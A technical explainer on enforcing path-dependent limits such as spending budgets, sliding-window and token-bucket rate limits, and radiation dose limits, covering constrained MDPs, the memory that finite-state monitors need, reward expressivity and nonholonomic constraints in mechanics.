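# Enforcing Path-Dependent Safety Limits: Cumulative Budgets and Rate Limits in Constrained Optimisation

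## What a path-dependent limit is

A path-dependent limit is a restriction that depends on what an agent has already done as well as on its current situation. Examples include a monthly spending cap, a rule against sending more than ten emails in any ten minutes, and a limit on the radiation dose a nuclear worker may receive over five years. An agent here is anything that chooses actions one after another, such as a robot, a delivery driver, or a language model with access to paid tools. A driver's current speed is enough to check whether they are obeying a speed limit, whereas checking a limit on weekly driving hours requires a record of the hours they have already driven that week.

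Such limits belong to constrained optimisation, the study of how to get the best result on one measure while keeping another within bounds. Most of the theory comes from operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

### States, histories and policies

Take an office agent that answers customers' questions. At each step it can search a free index, pay 2 dollars for a search in a commercial archive, send somebody a message, or stop. Its *state* at step t, written sₜ, is the summary of the situation that a model uses to predict what follows an action: here, which question is open and which documents the agent has found. Its action is aₜ, and the cost of that action is cₜ. The *history* is everything up to the present step:

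hₜ = (s₁, a₁, c₁, s₂, a₂, c₂, …, sₜ)

The notation in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) includes the costs in the history, so a rule that uses the history can take into account the money already spent.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly with some randomness. A history-dependent policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), can depend on the whole history hₜ, while a Markov policy, π(aₜ | sₜ, t), can depend only on the current state sₜ and the time t.

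A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these pieces with four more: transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, a number of steps n, and a probability distribution for the starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The aim is to find the policy that maximises the expected total reward, E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)]. The explainer *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that the agent in an ordinary MDP needs no history to act optimally, because the state already contains everything relevant to future reward.

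A *constrained MDP* adds a second quantity, cost, and a bound B on its expected total:

maximise E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)] subject to E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ B

A problem can have several costs, each with its own bound. The office agent has one bound on money and another on messages. Many papers multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less. A real bill counts every dollar in full, which corresponds to γ = 1.

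Suppose that the office agent may spend 50 dollars in a run, and that two runs have reached the same state, with the same question open and the same documents found. One run has spent 4 dollars, and the other, after a string of useless searches, has spent 49. The next archive search will turn up the same things in both runs, so the model can use one state for both. But the search will put only the second run over budget. A limit is path-dependent when two histories can end in the same state but differ in whether they satisfy the limit.

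Whether a limit is path-dependent depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes "dollars remaining", the two runs are no longer in the same state, and the budget becomes an ordinary condition on the current state. This technique, called state augmentation, appears often in the literature.

### Five kinds of limit

In the table, every condition with a t in it must hold at every step.

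| Kind of limit | Condition | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step cap | cₜ ≤ m | No single search above 2 dollars |
| Cumulative budget | c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B | At most 50 dollars in the run |
| Sliding-window limit | cₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + cₜ ≤ L | At most ten messages in any ten minutes |
| Token bucket | cₜ ≤ bₜ, where bₜ₊₁ = min(D, bₜ − cₜ + q) | An allowance of one message a minute, with at most ten saved up |
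| Balance limit | c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ e₁ + … + eₜ, where e is income | Never spend more than it has earned |

Only the per-step cap is not path-dependent, and it cannot replace the other limits. With a cap of 2 dollars, an agent that makes 400 archive searches spends 800 dollars without a single violation. A cap of m over n steps guarantees only that the total is at most n × m, which grows with the length of the run and gives no bound if the run has no fixed end. Lowering the cap is a poor remedy, because keeping a 400-step run within 50 dollars would require a fixed cap of 12.5 cents, and the agent could then never use the archive. A budget cannot replace the cap either, since a 50-dollar budget on its own permits a single 50-dollar purchase.

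A cap that changes with spending works better. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a total budget is equivalent to a per-step cap equal to whatever remains of the budget. Without discounting, let η₁ = B and ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − cₜ, so that ηₜ is the amount left before step t. The amount left at the end is B minus the total cost, so the run is within budget exactly when that amount is not negative. Because costs are never negative, η never rises. If it ends at zero or above, it was never below zero, so no step cost more than was left. The office agent's cap is 2 dollars after 24 archive searches and zero after 25. The drawback is that the cap now depends on the history.

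Many real limits look like sliding windows but apply to fixed blocks of time. A rule of "ten messages in each ten-minute block of the clock" permits ten messages at 9:59 and ten more at 10:00. A sliding-window limit forbids that burst because it must hold in every ten-minute stretch, wherever it begins. The AI company Anthropic uses fixed blocks for its caps on customers' spending on calls to its models. According to its *Rate limits* documentation, the standard caps are 500, 1,000 or 200,000 dollars per calendar month, depending on the customer's tier, and a customer who reaches the cap can make no more calls until the first day of the next month. A customer on the lowest of those tiers could therefore spend 500 dollars on 31 August and another 500 on 1 September.

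Anthropic uses a token bucket instead for its per-minute limits. As a tutorial from ONL, a university networking laboratory, explains, tokens flow into a bucket at a steady rate, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. A packet of data goes through only if the bucket holds enough tokens to cover it, and otherwise waits in a queue. Anthropic's service returns an error instead of queueing the request. In the table, q is the refill per step and D is the depth of the bucket. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* shows on a graph that the sender's running total can never rise more than D above the line for steady sending at the refill rate.

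A token bucket is looser than a sliding window with the same nominal limit. If a bucket holds 60 tokens and gains one per second, an agent that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and about 60 more over the next minute, for a total of about 120 under a nominal limit of 60 per minute. A bucket that holds only one token and refills at the same rate would prevent the burst without changing the long-run rate. Anthropic gives its customers a similar warning that a limit of 60 requests per minute may in practice mean one per second.

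Under a balance limit, unlike a plain budget, the total can go down as well as up, so the order of costs matters. McMahan and Zhu's example is a car whose fuel use is a cost, whose tank is the budget, and whose stops at filling stations are negative costs. With a full 50-litre tank, a driver who burns 30 litres, takes on 30 and burns 30 more arrives safely. A driver who plans to burn 30, burn another 30 and then take on 30 has the same total but runs out of fuel during the second leg. If costs are never negative, the total never falls, so checking the final total is as good as checking it at every step. A real tank also has a maximum capacity, which the running sum leaves out and the token bucket includes as the ceiling D.

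### Radiation dose: two time spans at once

Workplace radiation limits apply over both a long period and a short one. Doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), which account for the radiation's likely harm to the body. For workers over 18, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) limits the dose to an average of 20 mSv per year over five consecutive years (100 mSv in total) and to 50 mSv in any single year.

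Neither limit implies the other. A worker who received 50 mSv every year would satisfy the yearly cap but reach 250 mSv in five years, exceeding the 100 mSv that the average allows. One who received 100 mSv in a single year and none in the other four would satisfy the average but break the yearly cap. Under both limits, a worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year and 45 in the second has 5 mSv left for the remaining three. A colleague doing the same job under the same conditions may have nearly all of the allowance left.

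The rules agree more on the figures than on which five years count. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many national rules follow, averages over "defined periods of 5 years", according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. The IAEA fixes the day on which the averaging starts, which also reads most naturally as fixed blocks. Northern Ireland's 2017 regulations, in the schedule *Dose limits*, have the same 100 and 50 mSv limits but apply the 100 mSv limit to "any period of five consecutive calendar years", which is a sliding window.

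The difference can be large. Suppose a worker receives nothing for three years, then 50 mSv in each of years four to seven, then nothing again. Years one to five add up to 100 mSv, and so do years six to ten, so the worker stays within a limit of 100 mSv per fixed five-year block. But the worker has received 200 mSv in four years, and under the Northern Irish wording would breach the limit in year six, when the five-year total reaches 150 mSv. This is an arithmetical worst case rather than a description of practice, since the ICRP expects employers to keep doses well controlled even below the limits.

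Somebody also has to decide what counts toward the total, and when. The ICRP's limits exclude natural background radiation and a worker's own medical scans. When an adult breathes in or swallows radioactive material, the IAEA's rules generally count the dose from the following 50 years in the period of the intake. An agent's budget needs similar decisions, such as whether an archive search counts when the agent starts it or when the bill arrives.

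### Four readings of "within budget"

So far the costs have been known numbers, but in an MDP they depend partly on chance. The same policy may answer one question at no cost and need 30 archive searches for the next. A limit of "at most 50 dollars" is then ambiguous, and it has at least four interpretations in the literature.

The constrained MDP applies the limit **on average**: E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ B. If nine runs in ten cost 20 dollars and the tenth costs 320, the average is exactly 50 and the policy passes. Wachi and colleagues attribute this reading's popularity to its convenience, since expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward.

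**With high probability.** The chance of overspending must be small, P(c₁ + … + cₙ > B) ≤ δ, a form that the survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the cumulative constraints. With δ at 5 per cent, the policy just described fails because it overspends in a tenth of its runs. A policy that costs 10 dollars in 97 runs out of 100 and 2,000 dollars in the other three passes, although its average is about 70 dollars. A policy can therefore satisfy either limit and violate the other. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note, for robots that must avoid collisions, that a well-chosen bound on expected cost can imply a bound on the probability of harm, but the two are not equivalent. If costs are never negative, an average of at most 2.50 dollars ensures that no more than 5 per cent of runs reach 50 dollars,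 but an agent held to that average will leave most of its budget unused most of the time.

**On every run.** McMahan and Zhu require that the running total stay within the budget at every step, with probability one:

P(c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t) = 1

They call this an anytime constraint, though it is more commonly called a hard budget. They argue that a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average, and that a good average doesn't protect the people in a run that goes wrong. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints of this kind usually lead to lower rewards.

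**After every history.** Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, look forward instead of back. After any history that can actually occur, the expected discounted cost of what is still to come must stay under a threshold θ that depends on the current state:

E[cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + … | hₜ] ≤ θ(sₜ)

They object that a limit on the plain average holds only at the start of a run. Cheap early steps can offset very expensive later ones, and cheap runs can offset expensive ones. In the 320-dollar run, the agent presumably finds at some point that the question is hard, and from then on the expected bill is far above 50 dollars, however good the average looked beforehand.

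Neither this constraint nor the hard budget implies the other. With γ = 0.9, an agent that spends 5 dollars at every step forever has an expected discounted future cost of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 dollars after every history. It always meets a threshold of 50, but its actual spending passes 50 dollars at the eleventh step. Conversely, an agent that never exceeds 50 dollars in total may enter a state whose threshold is 10 with all 50 left to spend, so its expected discounted future cost can exceed that threshold.

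### Memory and enforcement

Every kind of limit, on any reading, raises two questions. The first is what somebody must remember to apply it. For a hard budget, the obvious candidate is the running total. McMahan and Zhu explain that without it the agent must either play too safe or risk an action that breaks the budget. A sliding window seems to need more than a total, because old messages drop out of the count and so their times matter.

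Limits also differ in who enforces them. In a constrained MDP, the limit is part of the problem the agent's policy solves, so whether the agent stays within it depends on how well the designer or the learning algorithm has solved that problem. With Anthropic's caps, the service counts the calls and refuses more once the cap is reached, whatever policy the customer's agent follows. This stops the spending, but it can happen halfway through a task, and an agent that did not plan for it may have spent the whole 50 dollars without answering the question.

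## Proofs about memory: which limits a finite state can track

A finite state can track most path-dependent limits if it records the right information about the past. A budget in whole cents, a sliding window and an ordinary token bucket can each be written as a condition on a current state with finitely many values. A balance limit cannot, unless the balance has an upper bound. The number of states can still be very large, and limits that look similar can need very different amounts of memory.

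### When two histories count as the same

Automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, has an exact test. Write a run as a log with one entry per step, where each entry comes from a finite list (say, "searched the archive" or "did not"). A limit sorts all possible logs into those that keep it and those that break it. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if no continuation w tells them apart:

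h ~ h′ when, for every w, "h then w" keeps the limit exactly if "h′ then w" keeps it

In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a machine with finitely many states can recognise the logs that keep the limit if and only if this relation produces finitely many classes of histories. The smallest such machine has one state per class. If two histories leave a machine in the same state, it accepts the same continuations after both, so histories from different classes must lead to different states. Conversely, the classes can themselves serve as states, because adding the same step to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories.

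The office agent has a 50-dollar budget, and each archive search costs 2 dollars. Two runs within budget are equivalent only if they contain the same number of searches, whenever those happened, because otherwise some number of further searches would fit one run and not the other. This gives 26 classes, for 0 to 25 searches, and one more for all runs that have overspent.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) uses the same observation for any budget B and any non-negative whole-number costs. It pairs each situation the agent can be in with the total cost so far. The set of pairs is generally infinite because the total can keep growing, but a planner can treat all totals above B as the same. This also works for costs that aren't whole numbers if there are only finitely many different ones, because only finitely many of their sums are at most B.

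A finite machine cannot exactly track total costs that vary continuously. For example, a robot whose energy use depends on its route through continuous space can arrive with any of infinitely many totals. Rounding every cost up to the next cent makes a finite machine sufficient again. The agent still cannot overspend, but the machine may block a purchase that would just have fitted within the budget.

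### Three actions in any ten steps

Sliding windows need more memory than budgets. Suppose that at each step the agent either acts or waits, and that no ten consecutive steps may contain more than three actions. To judge the next step, it is enough to remember the last nine. The number of nine-step records with zero, one, two or three actions is

1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130

so 130 states suffice. Some of them are redundant. Compare an agent that has waited for nine steps with one that acted nine steps ago and has waited since. The old action falls inside only one more window, the one ending at the coming step, and that window can reach at most two actions. The two records therefore allow exactly the same futures.

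The limit is equivalent to requiring each action to come at least ten steps after the action three places before it. The smallest machine therefore needs to track only how soon the agent may take each of its next three actions. For example, if the agent acted nine, five and two steps before the coming step, and that step is numbered 1, its next three actions can come no earlier than steps 2, 6 and 9 respectively. These earliest times are always three different steps out of the next ten, and every choice of three can arise. This gives 120 classes, the number of ways to choose three steps out of ten, plus one for histories that have already broken the limit.

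Control engineers use limits of the same form for missed deadlines, such as at most 2 misses in any 300 consecutive jobs. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) points out that these limits correspond to regular languages, which are the sets of logs that finite-state machines can recognise. By the count above, the 2-in-300 limit needs 44,850 states. The office agent's limit of ten messages in any ten minutes needs about 1.5 × 10²¹ states, assuming one-second steps and at most one message per second.

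How much that last number matters depends on what uses the memory. A monitor (a program outside the agent that may block its actions) only has to record which class the current history is in, and 71 bits are enough for that. Storing ten timestamps instead would take only slightly more memory. The number is a much bigger problem for a planner that has to choose an action for every possible state.

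Cheaper memories exist, but they enforce a different limit:

| Memory | States | Most actions in any ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the last nine steps | 130 | 3 |
| Earliest times for the next three actions | 120 | 3 |
| Counter that resets every ten steps | 40 | 6 |
| Token bucket, capacity 3, refill 0.3 per step | 31 | 5 |
| Token bucket, capacity 1, refill 0.3 per step | 11 | 3, never closer than four steps apart |

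The resetting counter stores a count from 0 to 3 and a position in the block. Like any limit on fixed blocks, it allows a full burst just before the reset and another just after, so six actions can occur in a row.

The level of the larger bucket is always a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 3, so it has 31 possible values. If the bucket starts full, the agent can act at steps 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 0.9 tokens at step 4. The agent has to wait one step, acts at step 5, waits two more steps and acts at step 8. It therefore acts five times in ten steps, although its long-run rate is three in ten, which matches the window limit.

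Adjusting the refill rate or the capacity cannot fix this. The limit needs 120 classes, so any machine with fewer states must be too loose or too strict after some histories. A bucket that allows three actions in a row, but never four in ten steps, must refill by less than a seventh of a token per step. Over a long run, the agent would get fewer than one action in seven steps, instead of the three in ten that the limit permits. The small bucket in the last row stays within the limit at close to the full rate, but it forbids every burst.

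### Joining the memory to the model

Once a machine tracks the limit, the *product construction* attaches it to the Markov decision process. Let u be the machine's memory state and δ its update rule, so that u′ = δ(u, a, c) after action a with cost c. A state of the product is a pair (s, u), and its transition probabilities are

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = the sum of P(s′, c | s, a) over all costs c with δ(u, a, c) = u′

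Here P(s′, c | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ at cost c. Rewards are unchanged. The path-dependent limit becomes "never enter a pair whose memory state means *limit broken*", which depends only on the current pair. A Markov policy on the product is a finite-memory policy on the original process.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a small example in which the extra memory is necessary. An agent starts in a single state with two actions. Going left earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, while going right ends the run. The agent may do at most Δ units of damage in any run, so the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state must go left with the same probability on every visit, and any probability above zero will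 sometimes lead to more than Δ lefts. The only such policy that stays within the limit always goes right, which earns the least.

A clock would be enough here, because every left move does exactly one unit of damage and the agent could count steps. If damage were random, the step count would no longer determine how much of the allowance was left. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining allowance to the state, with values from Δ down to 0. They prove that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original, and that policies that depend only on the enlarged state can achieve as much reward as any history-dependent policy that stays within the limit.

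Blocking the action that would break the limit is not always enough, since an earlier action may have made the violation unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues therefore compute the smallest allowance k* with which each action is safe:

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

where d is 1 if the move from s to s′ can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers the worst outcome, and the minimum assumes that the agent then does its best to avoid damage. If an action leads into a corridor where two units of damage are unavoidable, its k* is at least 2, and an agent with one unit left must not take it.

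When an agent has several limits, the numbers of memory states for each limit multiply. The 26 budget levels and the 120 window classes combine into up to 3,120 memory states, so a model with 1,000 states can grow to 3.12 million.

Some of these distinctions may be unnecessary in a particular model. For example, an agent whose future searches are all free doesn't need to remember its remaining budget. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) makes a similar reduction in economics, for people whose preferences depend on their past, for instance through habits. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the person gives each future plan the same value after either history, and if this stays true after each further step. Haskell proves that no smaller memory supports a step-by-step evaluation of plans. But consumption in this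 model is continuous, so the smallest memory need not be finite. Finding the best plan with this memory also requires that the merged state determine which actions are available, so a person with both habits and a hard budget would have to remember both.

### Doubling prices and unlimited balances

Tracking a budget usually takes far less memory than storing a full history, because many histories have the same total. That advantage disappears when an agent can accept or decline each of n offers priced at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every set of purchases then has a different total, so there are 2ⁿ possible totals, or 1,024 after ten offers and more than a billion after thirty.

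The memory must distinguish every spending total, because each one is its own equivalence class. Suppose the budget is 2ⁿ − 1 and the agent receives the same offers a second time. An agent that has spent x can still make purchases worth exactly 2ⁿ − 1 − x, but an agent that has spent more than x would exceed the budget by making them.

As Haase and Kiefer describe the general problem, adding a digit to a budget makes its description one character longer but multiplies the number of possible totals by about ten. A state space that tracks these totals can therefore be exponentially larger than the description of the problem, which affects how long it takes to compute a plan.

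A balance limit has infinitely many classes. Suppose an agent earns or spends one dollar at each step and must never spend more than it has earned. Histories consisting of 1, 2, 3, … earnings are all in different classes, because spending n dollars in a row is allowed after n earnings but not after fewer. By the Myhill–Nerode criterion, no finite machine can track the limit.

In practice the obstacle is minor. A 64-bit counter can hold a balance of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which no agent earning a dollar per step will ever reach. If a run has at most n steps, n + 1 balances are enough. A designer can also cap the recorded balance at D and ignore any savings above it. The agent will then never overspend, but it may be unable to use some of its savings. The proof rules out a single finite table of states that tracks the limit exactly in runs of every length. A planner that depends on such a table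 needs a ceiling, a fixed horizon or a different method.

One number is enough to track the case with infinitely many classes. A sliding window has only finitely many classes, but no single running total can distinguish them.

### Counting over long windows

Windows can also become too long to record in full. In *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002) studied the problem of keeping a running count of the 1s among the last N entries in a stream of 0s and 1s. They note that an exact count takes memory on the order of N bits. A plain counter fails because it doesn't record whether the entry that has just left the window was a 0 or a 1.

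This is consistent with the 71 bits for the office agent's messages. The stream here may contain any number of 1s, while an enforced cap of ten keeps them rare, so they take less memory to track. The saving almost vanishes for high caps. For example, tracking a limit of 500,000 actions in any million steps takes nearly a million bits.

Datar and colleagues propose a method that groups past actions into blocks. For each block, the program stores only the time of the latest action and the number of actions, which is always a power of two. Recent blocks are small and older ones large. When too many blocks of one size accumulate, the program merges the two oldest of that size into one of double the size. It drops a block once the block's latest action has left the window. Only the oldest block can lie partly outside the window, so the program counts half of that block's actions and all the actions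 in the other blocks.

The relative error is then at most ε, with memory on the order of (1/ε)(log N)² bits. The team also proved that every method, including randomised ones, needs at least this order of memory. By their formulas, a million-step window with a 10 per cent error takes at most 112 blocks of about 25 bits each, or roughly 2,800 bits. Enforcing a cap of 1,000 actions exactly over the same window would take about 11,400 bits.

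For a safety limit, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Counting half of the oldest block can give too low a total and let the agent exceed the cap. A monitor that counts the whole block never undercounts, but it may overcount by up to 2ε. With ε at 10 per cent, a monitor enforcing the cap of 1,000 might start refusing after 834 actions.

Accuracy is useful mainly near the cap, so Lee and Ting, in *Maintaining Significant Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, require a small relative error only when the share of 1s in the window reaches a chosen threshold. Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows*, measure the error as a share ε of the window length W and prove a lower bound for this version of only about 1/ε + log W bits. But an error of 1 per cent of a million-step window is 10,000 actions, which is too large to enforce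 a cap of 1,000. If refunds mean that entries can be negative as well as positive, even a rough estimate of the sum needs on the order of N bits.

### Writing the limit into the reward

A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, cannot express every task. This limits what a designer can achieve by adjusting the reward instead of adding memory, for example by fining the agent for every paid search. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. For each definition, they proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward captures.

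One of their examples amounts to a budget of one. An agent has the same two options in each of two states. Call the options "search" and "skip", and accept the three policies that search in at most one of the states. The value V of a policy is the sum of one term for its choice in the first state and one for its choice in the second, so

V(search, skip) + V(skip, search) = V(search, search) + V(skip, skip)

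If the three acceptable policies all have the same highest value v, then V(search, search) = v + v − v = v, so the forbidden policy is just as good. Abel and colleagues show that rewards can meet a weaker demand, which is to rank all three acceptable policies above the forbidden one without requiring them to be equally good. Lowering the rewards for searching in both states achieves this, but the best policy is then never to search, which is not what someone who sets a budget wants.

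By the same equation, no reward can make the two policies with exactly one search the only best ones. A reward can favour one of them, such as searching only in the first state, but if it leaves the choice between them open, it cannot rule out searching in both states.

These failures also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their polynomial-time algorithm either finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment or establishes that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A machine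 that tracks the limit itself does not have to be adjusted for each environment, because its only input is the log of actions and costs.

The difficulty comes partly from using only the environment's original states. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that these results require the reward to be Markov with respect to those states. Adding memory lifts that restriction. A *reward machine* does this by pairing the environment with a small automaton whose state determines which reward function applies.

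*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines. It counts one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Reward machines can rank the policies that choose different actions in two states above those that repeat one action, which Markov rewards cannot do. A reward machine does this by remembering the last action and giving a reward of 1 for each switch.

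Memory alone still cannot enforce a hard budget. Subramani and colleagues prove that a policy's discounted value under a reward machine changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. Consider an agent that enters a forbidden state with probability α at each step and can never leave it. As α approaches zero, the agent's value approaches that of an agent that never enters the state. A fixed penalty therefore cannot treat every positive α as equally unacceptable. If a risky action earns any extra reward, taking it with a small enough probability will be worth the penalty.

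A related problem arises when a limit must hold with high probability. Subramani and colleagues considered scores that can depend on the whole run in any way, with each policy judged by its average score. Even these scores cannot express the goal of reaching a certain probability of compliance and being indifferent to anything higher. If a score rewards staying within budget, a policy with 99 per cent compliance will always rank above one with 95 per cent, even if the designer needs only 95.

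A constraint separates what the agent should maximise from what it must not exceed. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Here, a policy is acceptable if its expected total on each reward reaches a given bound. In the two-state example, one extra quantity is enough, the number of searches, with a bound of one.

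That result covers policies that depend only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues also restrict their main comparison to these policies, though they show that their negative results hold for history-dependent policies too. They also note that a reward machine can distinguish two history-dependent policies that both make any given transition equally often on average.

Two agents that each toss a coin at the start can have that property. Depending on the coin, the first acts on all the odd steps or all the even steps, and the second acts on every step or never. At any given step, each has a probability of one half of acting. Under a limit of five actions in any ten steps, the first agent always complies, while the second breaks the limit in half of its runs. In a model with a single state, any bound on expected costs is either satisfied by both agents or violated by both. In the product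 with a window memory, only the first agent satisfies a bound of zero on expected visits to the "limit broken" state.

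## Non-integrable constraints in mechanics and control

Mathematicians use the word *non-integrable* for both costs and velocity constraints, with different meanings. A cost is non-integrable if its total depends on the route as well as the endpoints. An agent then needs a record of its spending, because its current position does not determine what it has spent. A velocity constraint is non-integrable if no constraint on position is equivalent to it. A budget on a non-integrable cost is a path-dependent limit, but a velocity constraint is not, even when it is non-integrable.

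### Costs that depend on the route

Suppose a robot drives across a floor from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Driving north or south is free. Driving east costs y per unit of distance, where y is the robot's north–south coordinate, and driving west earns the same amount back. The total cost of a route is

∫ y dx

If the robot drives east along y = 0 and then north, neither leg uses any of the budget. If it drives north first and then east along y = 1, the eastward leg uses 1. A budget of 0.5 allows the first route and forbids the second, although both end in the same place. For a route that never turns back west, the amount used is the area under the route, so the straight diagonal uses exactly 0.5.

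A cost P dx + Q dy is *exact* if some function Φ of position, called a potential, gives the cost of every route as Φ(end) − Φ(start). On a floor without holes, a cost is exact when

∂P/∂y = ∂Q/∂x

at every point. In the example P = y and Q = 0, so the two derivatives are 1 and 0 and the test fails. If driving north also cost x per unit of distance, both derivatives would be 1, the potential would be xy, and every route between the two corners would cost 1. By Green's theorem, the difference between the derivatives, added up over the area between two routes, gives the difference in their costs. Here the derivatives differ by 1 everywhere and the two routes enclose a unit square, so their costs differ by 1.

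The condition about holes is needed. Suppose the floor has a pillar and the cost is the anticlockwise angle the robot has moved around it. This cost passes the test at every point of the floor, but each anticlockwise lap adds 2π.

In a model with discrete states and moves, a cost is exact if it sums to zero around every cycle, where the cost of a move counts as negative if the cycle takes it backwards. On the four corners of the square, the cycle east, north, west, south costs 0 + 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the cost is not exact.

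Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, adapt this test to Markov decision processes with discounted rewards. They compare two-step routes with the same start and end, such as east-then-north and north-then-east, and call each such pair a diamond. If any two moves from the same state can be extended into a diamond, checking the diamonds is enough. When the two routes in every diamond have equal totals, the reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and every endless run from a state s₁ has the same total, −Φ(s₁). A budget on a cost of this form would therefore allow either every policy from s₁ or none.

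Non-negative costs are rarely exact, because if an agent can incur a positive cost and later return to the same state, the total over that cycle is positive rather than zero. The office agent does this whenever it pays for a useless search, so its cost becomes exact only if its state also records the payment.

### Wheels and parking

The weight on a rigid pendulum always moves at right angles to the arm. With the pivot at the origin, the weight's position (x, y) satisfies xẋ + yẏ = 0, where a dot means rate of change over time. This constraint is integrable because it is equivalent to x² + y² staying constant, which keeps the weight on a fixed circle. Constraints that reduce to conditions on position are called *holonomic*, and those that do not are *nonholonomic*.

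A rolling wheel is the standard nonholonomic example. In the lecture notes of Jean (2012), *Control of Nonholonomic Systems and Sub-Riemannian Geometry*, a unicycle touches the ground at (x, y) and faces in direction θ. It can roll forwards or backwards but cannot slip sideways:

ẋ sin θ − ẏ cos θ = 0

Parallel parking shows why a non-integrable constraint does not reduce to a constraint on position. A driver next to an empty space cannot slide sideways into it, but can get there by driving back and forth while steering. The driver has only two controls for three coordinates (two for the car's position and one for its angle), but can still move the car to any position and angle (Le Donne, 2024, *Metric Lie Groups. Carnot-Carathéodory spaces from the homogeneous viewpoint*).

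Checking the wheel constraint requires only the current heading and velocity, so a monitor can enforce it without memory. Two unicycles in the same place with the same heading may make the same moves, however they got there.

The *Frobenius condition* tests whether a velocity constraint is integrable. Write the constraint as A dx + B dy + C dθ = 0 and let v = (A, B, C). The constraint is integrable if

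v · (∇ × v) = 0

For the wheel, v = (sin θ, −cos θ, 0) and ∇ × v = (−sin θ, cos θ, 0). Their dot product is −sin²θ − cos²θ = −1, so the constraint is non-integrable everywhere.

This test differs from the one for exactness, and the two give different results for y dx. The cost y dx is not exact. But wherever y is not zero, the constraint y dx = 0 prevents the robot from moving east or west, which is equivalent to keeping x constant, a condition on position.

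The same condition can also be stated in terms of manoeuvres. Suppose a unicycle drives 10 cm forward, pivots 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the left, drives 10 cm back and pivots 0.1 radians to the right. It ends up facing the same way as before, but about 1 cm to the right of where it started. The *Lie bracket* of two motions gives the direction of this leftover displacement. For the unicycle, *Stabilization of non-admissible curves for a class of nonholonomic systems* (2019) gives the bracket as (sin θ, −cos θ, 0), which is exactly sideways. By the Frobenius theorem, velocity constraints reduce to position constraints when the brackets of the allowed motions never produce a new direction.

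The *Chow–Rashevskii theorem* covers the opposite case, where brackets, and brackets of brackets, supply every direction at every point of a connected space. An allowed path then joins any two points. Jean's proof first shows that short manoeuvres like the one above can reach every point near the start. The system can also retrace any path, so two points that can reach a common point can reach each other. The sets of mutually reachable points are therefore separate open regions. A connected space cannot be split into two or more such regions, so there is only one.

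Such manoeuvres are inefficient over short distances, because the amount of driving and turning grows roughly with the square root of the sideways distance. Shifting the unicycle sideways by a quarter of a centimetre, for example, takes half as much driving and turning as shifting it by a whole centimetre.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Jean gives an example with coordinates x, y and z, in which z can change only while x is positive. No local manoeuvre affects z where x is negative, but the agent can still reach every point by travelling to where x is positive, changing z there and coming back.

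### Turning a budget into a coordinate

The two meanings of "non-integrable" meet when the robot's running cost becomes an extra coordinate z. Let z start at zero and change according to

ż = yẋ

A budget of 0.5 on the final total now requires the robot to end with z ≤ 0.5, and a hard budget requires z ≤ 0.5 throughout. Both are conditions on position in a three-dimensional space.

The equation for z is a velocity constraint, dz − y dx = 0. With v = (−y, 0, 1), we get ∇ × v = (0, 0, 1) and v · (∇ × v) = 1, so the constraint is non-integrable. If it were integrable, z would be a function of x and y, and we would not need to store it. On a floor without holes, the equation for z is integrable if and only if the cost is exact.

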